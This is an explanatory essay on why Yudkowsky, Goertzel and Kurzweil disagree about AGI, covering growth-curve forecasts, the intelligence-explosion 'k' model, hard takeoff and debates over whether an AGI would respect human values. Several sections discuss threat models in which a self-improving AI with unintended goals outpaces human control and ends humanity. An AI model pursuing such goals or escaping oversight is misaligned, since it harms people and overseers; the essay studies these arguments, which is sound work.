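# Why Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil disagree about the future of AI, and how such disagreement should affect confidence

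## The three thinkers and the question their disagreement raises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and Ray Kurzweil are American writers on artificial intelligence who have argued for more than 25 years that machines will one day outthink people. They share most of their premises but expect very different outcomes. Yudkowsky thinks the machines will kill everyone if anybody builds them with methods like today's. Goertzel is trying to build them in the open and expects them to greatly benefit people. Kurzweil expects people to merge with them by about 2045. All three know the others' arguments well and have had decades to find mistakes in them.

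### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

Much of the dispute concerns the transition from AGI to superintelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at intellectual work would therefore surpass them at designing machines, its successor would do better still, and so on. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. In a hard takeoff, the loop runs so fast that people have no time to respond between the first roughly human-level AI and a superintelligence.

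Someone can accept that an AI could repeatedly improve itself and still doubt that it would improve quickly. In a LessWrong discussion in 2010, a commenter called soreff gave the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code. It can compile itself, and the faster copy can use the time it saves for further optimization, but the gains soon run out. Another commenter, gwern, answered that a compiler has to produce code equivalent to what it receives, a limit that need not apply to a mind. Neither point is much evidence of how an AGI would fare, but together they show that the argument is about whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

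Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's early name for AI whose designers have made sure that its goals are good for people and stay that way, since a system that rewrites its own code might lose its original goals. "Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. It refers to the transformation that smarter-than-human intelligence would bring, but the three men mean different things by it.

### Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky

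Kurzweil, the eldest, made his name as an inventor. He graduated from MIT in 1970 and in 1976 released a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. He later developed music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made him the best-known advocate of the view that information technology improves at a steady exponential rate. He joined Google in 2012. His predictions have barely changed. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, by which he means people multiplying their intelligence by joining their brains to computers. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which also has a chapter on the dangers.

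Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989 and has spent most of his career trying to build AGI. He helped spread the term with a volume he edited with Cassio Pennachin in 2007. His long-running open-source project, OpenCog, combines methods such as logical inference and evolutionary search around a shared store of knowledge. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a decentralized marketplace for AI services, partly because he does not want one company or state to control AGI. He expects AGI within years rather than generations. In 2010 he argued against what he called the "Scary Idea" of Yudkowsky's institute, that AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end humanity. In 2025 he published an essay rejecting Yudkowsky's latest book.

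Yudkowsky, the youngest of the three, attended neither high school nor university. In 2000, at about twenty, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), at first to hasten the arrival of AI. Within a few years he concluded that AI would probably be catastrophic, and the institute turned to Friendly AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He wrote about errors of reasoning on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog, and in 2009 spun off LessWrong, an online forum for "applied rationality", according to *rat traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence chosen goals, that one grown with present methods would end up with goals that leave no place for people, and that governments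 should stop the work by international agreement. They decline to say in which year superintelligence would arrive.

Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil agree on much. All three think the brain is a physical system whose abilities other physical systems could match, and none thinks evolution reached the highest possible level of intelligence. They also expect AGI this century and think it would change human life more than any earlier invention has.

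They have also worked together. Goertzel was SIAI's director of research for a time, and Kurzweil helped SIAI found the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference. So we can't explain their disagreement by saying they had never heard one another's arguments.

### A donor's question in 2010

In August 2010, the LessWrong user XiXiDu asked on the site whether he should believe SIAI's claims. He was a German who said he had failed secondary school, and he had donated to the institute. He could follow many of the individual arguments but could not tell how much credence to give them as a whole. He called them "a castle in the air" because they looked to him like estimates based on other estimates, consistent with each other but not reviewed by outsiders.

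He then asked why, if Yudkowsky was right, the economist Robin Hanson, Kurzweil and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge were not "running amok" to warn everyone, or at least giving the institute all they had. He asked the same about Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. This is a sensible question for a layman, who cannot check the argument himself but can watch the people who could. If they know the argument and carry on as before, perhaps they have found something wrong with it.

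Other commenters soon showed that the premise was only half true. One quoted an essay in which Vinge named human extinction as a possible result of the Singularity. Carl Shulman, a researcher then close to the institute, reported that Hanson expected that, after more thought, he would put the existential risk from all AI causes somewhere between 1% and 50%. Hanson also expected computer emulations of human brains to come before other AI, and AI's abilities to grow fairly slowly. By Shulman's account, Kurzweil had conceded that there was no foolproof way to make AI safe, but thought that AI would probably be well integrated with human society.

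People may also stay silent for reasons other than doubt. A commenter wrote that the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at "somewhat more than one-half" and took the disasters that might follow seriously, yet would probably have kept quiet for some time had he not been invited to the Singularity Summit. Chalmers had described a stigma around the subject that came from science fiction and the early failures of AI. Public silence is therefore weak evidence that someone is unworried. But these points don't fully answer XiXiDu's question, because Hanson and Kurzweil had examined the danger and granted that it existed without coming to share Yudkowsky's confidence or urgency. XiXiDu later cited a professional AGI researcher who had been a member of SIAI and disagreed with it, a description that fits Goertzel, and asked, "Why would I disregard his opinion in favor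 of yours?"

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky was busy preparing that year's Summit and answered piecemeal. On donations, he told XiXiDu to discount each cause by the probability that its claims were true, then give everything to the one with the best expected return per dollar. This is standard economic advice for a small donor, but it did not help XiXiDu estimate the probability, which he had said he could not judge.

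An anonymous commenter put that difficulty more sharply, objecting that SIAI's conclusions seemed to rest on long chains of reasoning, which become less probable with each uncertain step. (Ten independent steps at 90% each give about 35%.) Yudkowsky answered that there was hardly any chain. Most of the length, he said, came from rebutting bad objections, and the main claims were what he called antipredictions, statements that sound bold but only deny something far more specific. For example, the claim that an AI will not think at human speed sounds like a forecast, but it rules out only a narrow band in a very wide range of possible speeds. He argued similarly that most possible minds do not have goals that are good for people, so an AI that nobody has carefully made Friendly will probably not be Friendly.

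The reply makes a strong case about speed but a weaker one about goals. Other commenters objected that programmers build particular systems for particular purposes rather than picking at random from all possible minds. What matters is how those systems tend to turn out, and counting possible minds cannot settle that without an account of how people make them.

The replies most relevant to disagreement were about the critics themselves. XiXiDu had mentioned the novelist Charles Stross among people who knew these ideas and were not alarmed. Yudkowsky answered that XiXiDu's "smart friends and favorite SF writers" were "not remotely close" to LessWrong's standards of rationality. Much of this judgment depended on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had defended it on LessWrong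 and thought it obviously true. He suggested that if XiXiDu had read the defense and was still unsure, his real question was what someone without the general intelligence ("g-factor") to follow the arguments should believe about SIAI.

When a commenter called JoshuaZ asked for evidence about those standards, Yudkowsky said he had meant the ones he held himself to when writing there. This narrowed the claim but made the comparison personal. Another user then asked whether Hanson, too, was stupid for not being convinced. Yudkowsky replied that if Hanson was unconvinced about many-worlds, "it would start to become a serious possibility".

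The last remark was about physics and may have been half a joke, but the method behind it is worth considering. If you are sure of the answer to one hard question, you can use it to test whose judgment to trust on another, and this is not circular as long as the two questions are separate. But many-worlds is a questionable test, because physicists who know the mathematics far better than Yudkowsky disagree about it. One commenter had recently met someone with very high scores on intelligence and admissions tests who preferred a rival interpretation, and he thought the person's taste in theories explained this better than any lack of ability. Since so many qualified people would fail the test, it may be measuring whether they agree with the person applying it.

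Yudkowsky also distanced himself from Kurzweil. He wrote that nobody at SIAI argued from exponential growth, which he called "a strictly Kurzweilian obsession". He had thought XiXiDu was looking for an excuse not to help, but he withdrew the judgment and apologized when he learned that XiXiDu was a donor. An academic XiXiDu had written to dismissed Yudkowsky as a high-school dropout who had never written a computer program. A commenter then linked to a page that Yudkowsky had produced with a program he wrote himself.

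XiXiDu's favorite reply came from a reader who said that Yudkowsky could argue for many-worlds with "completely made-up claims, and I'd have no way to tell". A reader who can't check the claims has to rely heavily on comparing the people who disagree.

### What "similar standing" can mean

Philosophers who write about disagreement ask what you should do when an epistemic peer, roughly someone as well placed as you are to judge the question, reaches a different answer. Their work can be applied to Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil only once it is clear in what respect the three might be equals. The 2010 thread conflated several kinds of standing.

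Yudkowsky's remark about g-factor concerned general ability, on which the three men are hard to compare. All of them are plainly able, and nobody has given them the same test. The high scorer who rejected many-worlds shows that able people can still disagree when the evidence is thin.

A commenter called rwallace appealed to a separate criterion, knowledge of the subject, when he named Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as a far better-qualified skeptic than Stross. He told Yudkowsky that on credentials it was "flat out no contest". He also said Norvig thought AGI work should wait a couple of decades, but could not produce the reference when Shulman asked for it. Readers can compare what Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil know about particular parts of the subject, but not about the subject as a whole. Goertzel has the most experience of trying to build general systems. Kurzweil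 has brought working products to market and has spent decades collecting data on the pace of technology. Yudkowsky has thought longest about what a very capable machine would do with the goals its makers gave it, and how those goals could go wrong. None of them has studied a superintelligence, because none has ever existed, so readers have to rely on their expertise in neighboring fields.

A record of correct forecasts would be better evidence than either, because it tests judgment about the future directly. Kurzweil has published dozens of dated predictions that anyone can score. Goertzel and Yudkowsky have left fewer. Yudkowsky's central claim is also hard to score, as XiXiDu noticed when he asked what data could surprise someone who held it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could expect the kind of experimental confirmation in which someone builds an unfriendly AI and it destroys the world.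 That is reasonable, but it means that his record has to come from smaller claims made along the way.

So the three are comparable on knowledge, with each ahead in a different part of the subject, and to a limited extent on forecasts. On general ability there is no useful comparison to make. Nothing here picks out one of them as the man to believe, which leaves the content of their disagreement. It has three candidate sources:

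- **Timelines.** Kurzweil thinks that trends give the date of AGI and that some sixteen years of gradual change will follow it, while Yudkowsky thinks that nobody can know the date and that the last stretch may be very short.
- **Architecture.** Goertzel thinks that a well-designed system which grows up among people will have goals its makers can understand and shape, and Yudkowsky thinks that no known design gives them that control.
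- **Values.** Goertzel expects benevolence to come more easily to greater minds, Kurzweil expects AI to carry human values because people will be part of it, and Yudkowsky holds that almost any goal can go with any degree of intelligence.

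## Kurzweil against Yudkowsky: does progress follow a predictable curve?

Kurzweil gets his dates by extending trends in computing. He attributes them to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) follows computing through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one kind neared its limits, another replaced it, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing exponentially. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of the five. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next.

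*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the mathematics. (Max More is a philosopher and an early advocate of using technology to overcome human limits.) Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a fixed sum buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power. Each therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which makes the growth exponential. He adds that spending on computers has also grown exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. By his figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002.

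### How Kurzweil reaches 2029 and 2045

To predict when AI will arrive from the falling price of computing, Kurzweil has to estimate how much computing a brain does. He measures this in calculations per second (cps) and scales up from parts of the brain that researchers had imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, used the layer of the retina that detects edges and motion. It makes about ten million detections a second, and Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that piece of retina, so the whole brain would need roughly 10¹⁴ cps (100 trillion). An estimate based on the brain's system for locating sounds also gives about 10¹⁴, and one based on a simulated piece of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, gives 10¹⁵. Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ to be safe.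 Copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, might take 10¹⁹.

The agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because all three start from brain regions that handle sensing and movement, and assume that the regions used for reasoning need about as much computing for their size. But an error here would not change Kurzweil's forecast much. On his curve, the Singularity would come only about eight years later if the brain needed a thousand times more computing, and about 21 years later if it needed a billion times more.

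In 2005, $1,000 bought a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil expected it to buy 10¹⁶, his estimate for one human brain, by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialized chips and spare capacity on idle computers. He allowed roughly ten more years for the software, which is consistent with his date of 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

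Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from comparing computing capacity with that of all human brains. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s and the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's spending would then buy 10²⁶ cps, the capacity of ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. He does not call this the Singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps, so $1 trillion would buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

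The steady yearly doubling that Kurzweil is famous for is too slow for his 2045 date. The growth rate has to keep rising as well. If computing power per dollar doubles every year from 10⁹ in 2005, then 27 doublings bring it to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2032, which matches Kurzweil's figure. Another factor of a billion takes 30 more doublings. At one a year they would last until 2062, so to fit them in by 2045 computing power has to double about every five months. Kurzweil thought that specialized chips and idle machines would probably raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10²⁰, and from there a doubling every eight months would be enough.

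### The software problem

Kurzweil himself says that hardware is not enough for a mind. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued the same point in *Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes his case that human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to gain that understanding by 2045.

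In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only an essay from 2001 and appeared not to have read the book. The book's answer starts from the human genome, which holds about 800 million bytes, most of them redundant. Kurzweil estimates that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the program file for Microsoft Word. He argues that the design of a brain can't be more complicated than the instructions for growing it. The cerebellum has more than half of the brain's neurons, and its basic wiring pattern repeats billions of times. Researchers could therefore work out the brain's principles region by region, and by 2002 Kurzweil counted about two dozen of several hundred regions as done.

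The genome limits how much design there is to discover, but not how long the discovery will take, since a short program can be very hard to understand. Kurzweil also had nothing like a century of price data for the modeling of brain regions. He told More that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, which would make them only about three times as productive after a decade. So his estimate of ten years for software is his own judgment about brain research, added to a trend in hardware.

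Yudkowsky disputes Kurzweil's dates. When the science writer John Horgan asked him how their visions differ, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky answered that AI is a software problem and that nobody can time it with Moore's law. He expects the first strong AIs to owe as little to neuroscience as the first airplanes owed to the look of birds. The only threshold he cares about is when AI becomes able to improve itself strongly, and he says no graph shows progress toward it. He added that if nobody knows where this threshold is, nobody can know that it is far away.

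Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are closer on brain modeling than this suggests. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) grants that brain research had until recently contributed little to AI. He offers brain modeling as "an existence proof", a route that would work even if nobody found a better one, and argues that a shortcut would only make AI come sooner.

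### Merging with machines, and the dangers

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines between 2029 and 2045. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online discussion with the novelist, he described billions of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries that would extend a person's thinking. People would first merge with the machines and then gradually evolve into them. He counted the result as human because it would grow out of human civilization, and said that it was "not an alien invasion". He expected superintelligences to use a trivial part of their capacity to serve people who declined to merge.

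The host, editor Gardner Dozois, asked why such superior beings would bother. Vinge quoted Yudkowsky, who had said at a conference, "They were designed originally to like us." Kurzweil answered that they would want to preserve what came before them, "for a while anyway", as people value things from their own past. Yudkowsky's answer depends on designers getting the machines' goals right, while Kurzweil's attributes the machines' goodwill to their origins.

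In the chat, Kurzweil called an unstoppable engineered pathogen a grave danger, and he worried about "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and need not be intelligent. He took some comfort in how defenders had kept computer viruses to a nuisance. *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter on peril that discusses giving up certain technologies, building defenses, and protecting against unfriendly AI. He thought a disaster big enough to halt progress was possible but unlikely, because the trends he tracked had continued smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression.

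That is good evidence that wars don't stop progress in computing, but it is little evidence about a danger that the progress itself creates. Merging with machines would help with that danger only if the merged humans kept up with the other machines, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would. He told Horgan that engineers built cars for a hundred years before they could start fitting horses with robotic exoskeletons, and that an ordinary car would still outrun such a horse.

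### Yudkowsky's complaint of 2002

Yudkowsky was most puzzled that the arrival of superhuman AI made no difference to Kurzweil's curves. He was in the audience for the 2002 chat and asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Kurzweil replied that a machine able to pass the Turing test would not transform history at once. He said it would "take a bit longer" for people to build many more of these machines, and for the machines to develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology.

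Yudkowsky found this bizarre. Within days he wrote to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, where Goertzel had been defending Kurzweil as someone who was helping people understand what was coming. In the message, *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) recalled another exchange, in which he had asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil had said that this was another reason to expect Moore's law "to remain on course". Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's Singularity was only "the ordinary progress of technology", in which industry would produce superhuman minds as one more product and then continue at the same pace.

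Yudkowsky also accused Kurzweil of predicting the Singularity while seeing no role for anyone in steering it. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil took any suggestion that people must act to make it happen, or to make it go well, as a flaw in his argument, because it implied that the Singularity might not happen or might go badly. Yudkowsky called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and described his own circle as people with a cause, but he allowed that Kurzweil was probably doing more good than harm.

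The charge is partly unfair. Four months earlier, Kurzweil had told More that he too disliked "passive singularitarianism", the habit of waiting for technology to save you, and that technology could go badly wrong. Yudkowsky also claimed Kurzweil would never admit that AI might come from a general understanding of intelligence rather than from models of the brain. But Kurzweil had already said in the dialogue with More that copying the brain was not the only way to build AI.

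Yudkowsky read Kurzweil correctly on the pace of progress. Kurzweil told More that halting progress was "essentially impossible" and compared obstacles to stones in a river that the water flows around. When a programmer in the chat asked how he could help, Kurzweil said that the Singularity would come from thousands of smaller advances and that there was no single project to join. Yudkowsky then asked what he would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted that there would be such a clear threshold, and suggested "Respect your elders". He thought people could influence how the technology turned out, but not that any one team's choices would matter much.

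### The k model

Yudkowsky's rival model is based on rounds of self-improvement instead of years. Suppose an AI makes an improvement of size 1 to itself, and this makes it smart enough to find further improvements of size k. Those lead to improvements of size k², then k³, and so on. If k is 0.9, the improvements shrink each round and their total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. If k is 1.1, the improvements keep growing for as long as k stays at that value.

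| k | Tenth follow-on round | Fiftieth follow-on round | Total after fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 9.95 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 1,281 |

A small difference in k therefore separates an AI that soon stops improving from an intelligence explosion. But the model doesn't specify how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The rise was this slow only because a few of the neutrons came late, from the decay of other atoms. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second.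 Fermi knew this because he understood uranium, but someone who had only watched the graph and kept adding bricks could have been caught unprepared by a much faster rise.

Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument that minds behave like uranium. For an AI, the length of a round would depend on the kind of improvement. Designing a chip and building a factory for it takes years, but an AI might rewrite its own code, or rent more computers, in hours. He points out that an investment growing by a factor of 1.001 every hour is far better than one growing a hundredfold in a year. (Over a year of reinvestment, the hourly one grows more than 6,000-fold.) An AI improving itself would take the quick gains first.

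### What would determine k

Nobody has measured k for an AI, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate it. He says it would depend on whether the AI put its gains into more copies of itself, faster hardware, a larger mind or better algorithms. He expects better algorithms to help the most and extra copies the least, since no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human.

The case for a low k is that many problems get harder very quickly. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. If self-improvement is like this, the next improvement would soon be too hard even for a smarter AI. Science may be an example. The number of papers grows exponentially, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

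But chess programs also improved through better algorithms. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and did 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. Yudkowsky's favorite evidence for a high k is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to find. And people have never been able to use the gains from their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could.

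This evidence makes it hard to believe that human intelligence is close to a ceiling, but it doesn't show that k is above 1. Evolution did not get smarter as it went along, and an engineer may find the next step much easier or much harder than evolution did. k could also exceed 1 while an AI fixes its obvious faults and then fall below 1, in which case the process would stop well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky writes that no single law covers all his examples, and concedes that his model makes only "vague qualitative predictions". We can conclude from it that a sudden rise is possible, but not how likely it is.

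### Would the curve bend?

In the same paper, Yudkowsky noted that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to remarks made on the spot, and that Kurzweil might have changed his mind since. He then applied the argument to Moore's law. In his example, human researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the researchers are instead programs running on those chips, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and after 36 months the speed is infinite.

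Yudkowsky doesn't believe in the infinity. He argues that Moore's law should not hold once engineers think faster, because they produced it while thinking at a constant speed. Even a regularity that has lasted for decades can fail when the conditions behind it change. He compares this to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that low unemployment went with high inflation, but when the Federal Reserve tried to lower unemployment by raising inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted.

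The example assumes that only thinking takes time. If nine of the original 18 months went instead to experiments and building factories, which faster thinking cannot shorten, the second doubling would take 13.5 months and the third 11.25, and none would take less than nine. Progress would end up twice as fast as before but still exponential, much like Kurzweil's own curve with its rising growth rate.

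Max More raised a similar objection against Kurzweil, that slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil replied that farmers who still plow with oxen have not slowed Intel down. Yudkowsky could give the same reply, since those farmers would not slow down an AI that was improving its own code. But the AI would still have to wait for factories if it needed new chips, so a lot depends on how much it could improve through software alone.

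In February 1999 Moravec wrote to Kurzweil that separate inventions multiply each other's effects, so computing power might grow exponentially with knowledge rather than in proportion to it, as Kurzweil had assumed. With that one change, both become infinite at a definite date. Mathematically, this is the same equation as Yudkowsky's for researchers who run on their own chips. Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Moravec then noticed that the infinity appears even if computing power grows less steeply than the square of knowledge. (Any power of knowledge above the first is enough.) Kurzweil found such growth hard to imagine and assumed that actual growth would fall just short of it. He told More that the choice between a smooth surge and a sudden wall came down to "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

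Kurzweil's equations also show why AI causes no break in his curve. In his equations, computers add to knowledge in the same way every year, so the feedback loop has been running since the first calculating machines. Yudkowsky thinks the important loop starts only when machines can do the research themselves.

### Three schools and one word

On the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these positions into three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so you can use them to predict when AI will arrive. The core claim of Event Horizon, Vinge's school, is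 that minds smarter than ours would make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds appear. The core claim of Intelligence Explosion, Yudkowsky's own school, is Good's feedback loop. Its strong claim is that k exceeds 1 and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

The core claims support one another. Technology used to build better technology could lead to smarter minds, which could then improve themselves and make the world hard to foresee. But the strong claims conflict, because anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 is predicting what Vinge's school calls unpredictable, and is assuming a steady pace where Yudkowsky's school expects a leap. Someone can therefore accept all three core claims and still have to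 choose among the strong ones, and evidence that technology has accelerated doesn't help with that choice.

Part of the disagreement is about what "Singularity" means. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, tied the coming change to the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". By that definition, Kurzweil's forecasts put the Singularity soon after 2029. But Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, defined it as a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he dates to 2045. In his reply to Kelly, he denied that it was a single moment or a point of infinite growth. He compared it to the internet, which doubled in size every year. Only a few thousand scientists noticed when it was growing from 10,000 machines, but ten years later, when it was growing from 10 million, it changed the world. Yudkowsky eventually stopped using the word, telling Horgan that people had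 given it too many incompatible meanings.

### How much of the dispute is real

The difference over definitions explains the title of Yudkowsky's 2002 message and some of its scorn. It also partly explains the gap between 2029 and 2045, since Kurzweil expected important developments before 2045.

Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagree less about the date of human-level AI than one might expect. Yudkowsky says that nobody can know the date, so he doesn't rule out 2029, the year Kurzweil predicts. He objects to Kurzweil's confidence and to his method of extrapolating from a graph, and he could still reject that method if human-level AI did arrive in 2029.

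Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how progress would go after the first AGI. Suppose both agreed that it would arrive in 2029. Kurzweil would still expect about sixteen years in which people could merge with the machines and deal with dangers as they appeared. In 2013, Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might take years or months to reach superintelligence, but might also take only days or seconds. If it took days, people would have no time to merge, and the goals of the first such AI would largely decide the future. In a footnote, he wrote that whether a hard takeoff ended badly would depend strictly on the AI's goals, and so perhaps on whether its programmers had known how to choose them.

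## Goertzel against Yudkowsky: is disaster the likely result of building AGI?

Yudkowsky and Goertzel have argued for 25 years about what an AGI would want. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel recalls a visit Yudkowsky made in 2000 to Webmind, Goertzel's New York company. Webmind was openly trying to build AGI, and Yudkowsky came to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. He also showed Goertzel a programming language called Flare, which Yudkowsky was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel calls this a contradiction. As he tells it, Yudkowsky has alternated ever since between thinking that only he could build AGI safely and thinking that anyone who builds it will kill everyone. But Yudkowsky could have held each view in turn without contradicting himself if he once hoped to solve the safety problem and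 later stopped expecting anyone to solve it in time.

In 2008, SIAI and Goertzel's later company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, and Goertzel became SIAI's Director of Research. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), he wrote that OpenCog was the only research he had directed there, and that he gave up the title after SIAI decided OpenCog was outside its focus. In 2025 he recalled being "Head of Research" in the early 2000s and leaving in friendly disagreement over fundamentals.

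Goertzel's 2010 account is more reliable because he wrote it soon after the events and in more detail. The difference matters to anyone who, like XiXiDu, gives extra weight to an insider's dissent. Goertzel knew the institute's people and arguments well, but he never ran its work on Friendly AI. The two sides stayed on good terms, and *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) still listed him as an adviser to the institute.

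### The Scary Idea

Goertzel wrote the 2010 essay because people kept telling him, on his blog and by email, that OpenCog would kill everyone if it worked. One commenter compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the general claim that any advanced AGI built without a proof of safety would very probably kill everyone. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology, but he objected to concluding from this that it very probably would.

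He had found no clear statement of the argument anywhere, so he assembled one himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
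- A hard takeoff from an AGI that nobody has proved Friendly would very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed if you accepted the premises. He found the one about random minds plausible and doubted the other three.

### Random minds and fragile values

Yudkowsky's argument about random minds starts from the number of possible minds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates how large that number could be. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and any claim that no mind has a certain property has that many chances to be false. Humans all share the same basic brain anatomy, so they occupy a tiny part of this range and are a poor guide to the rest.

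Goertzel's main objection, which commenters also raised in XiXiDu's thread, is that nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, he recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon of SIAI told students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she cited the low odds that a mind picked at random would be friendly. He answered that he wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly humanlike architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was not zero, which he had never denied.

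Yudkowsky and Soares now rely on a different argument. Companies make today's AI by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time so that the system scores better in training. MIRI's *Orthogonality*, on the website for their book, summarizes one chapter as arguing that the only preferences gradient descent makes especially easy to instill are complex, weird and unintended ones. Goertzel's objection doesn't answer this argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI developers don't pick minds at random and argue that the developers' method favors the wrong ones. The new argument is also easier to test, because researchers can examine the systems that training produces.

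In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving a single human value out of an AI could make the future worthless. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery or friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. He thinks more than one value is this important, though not all are. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet it produced people who want novelty for its own sake, and he sees no reason to expect an AI to develop the same want on its own.

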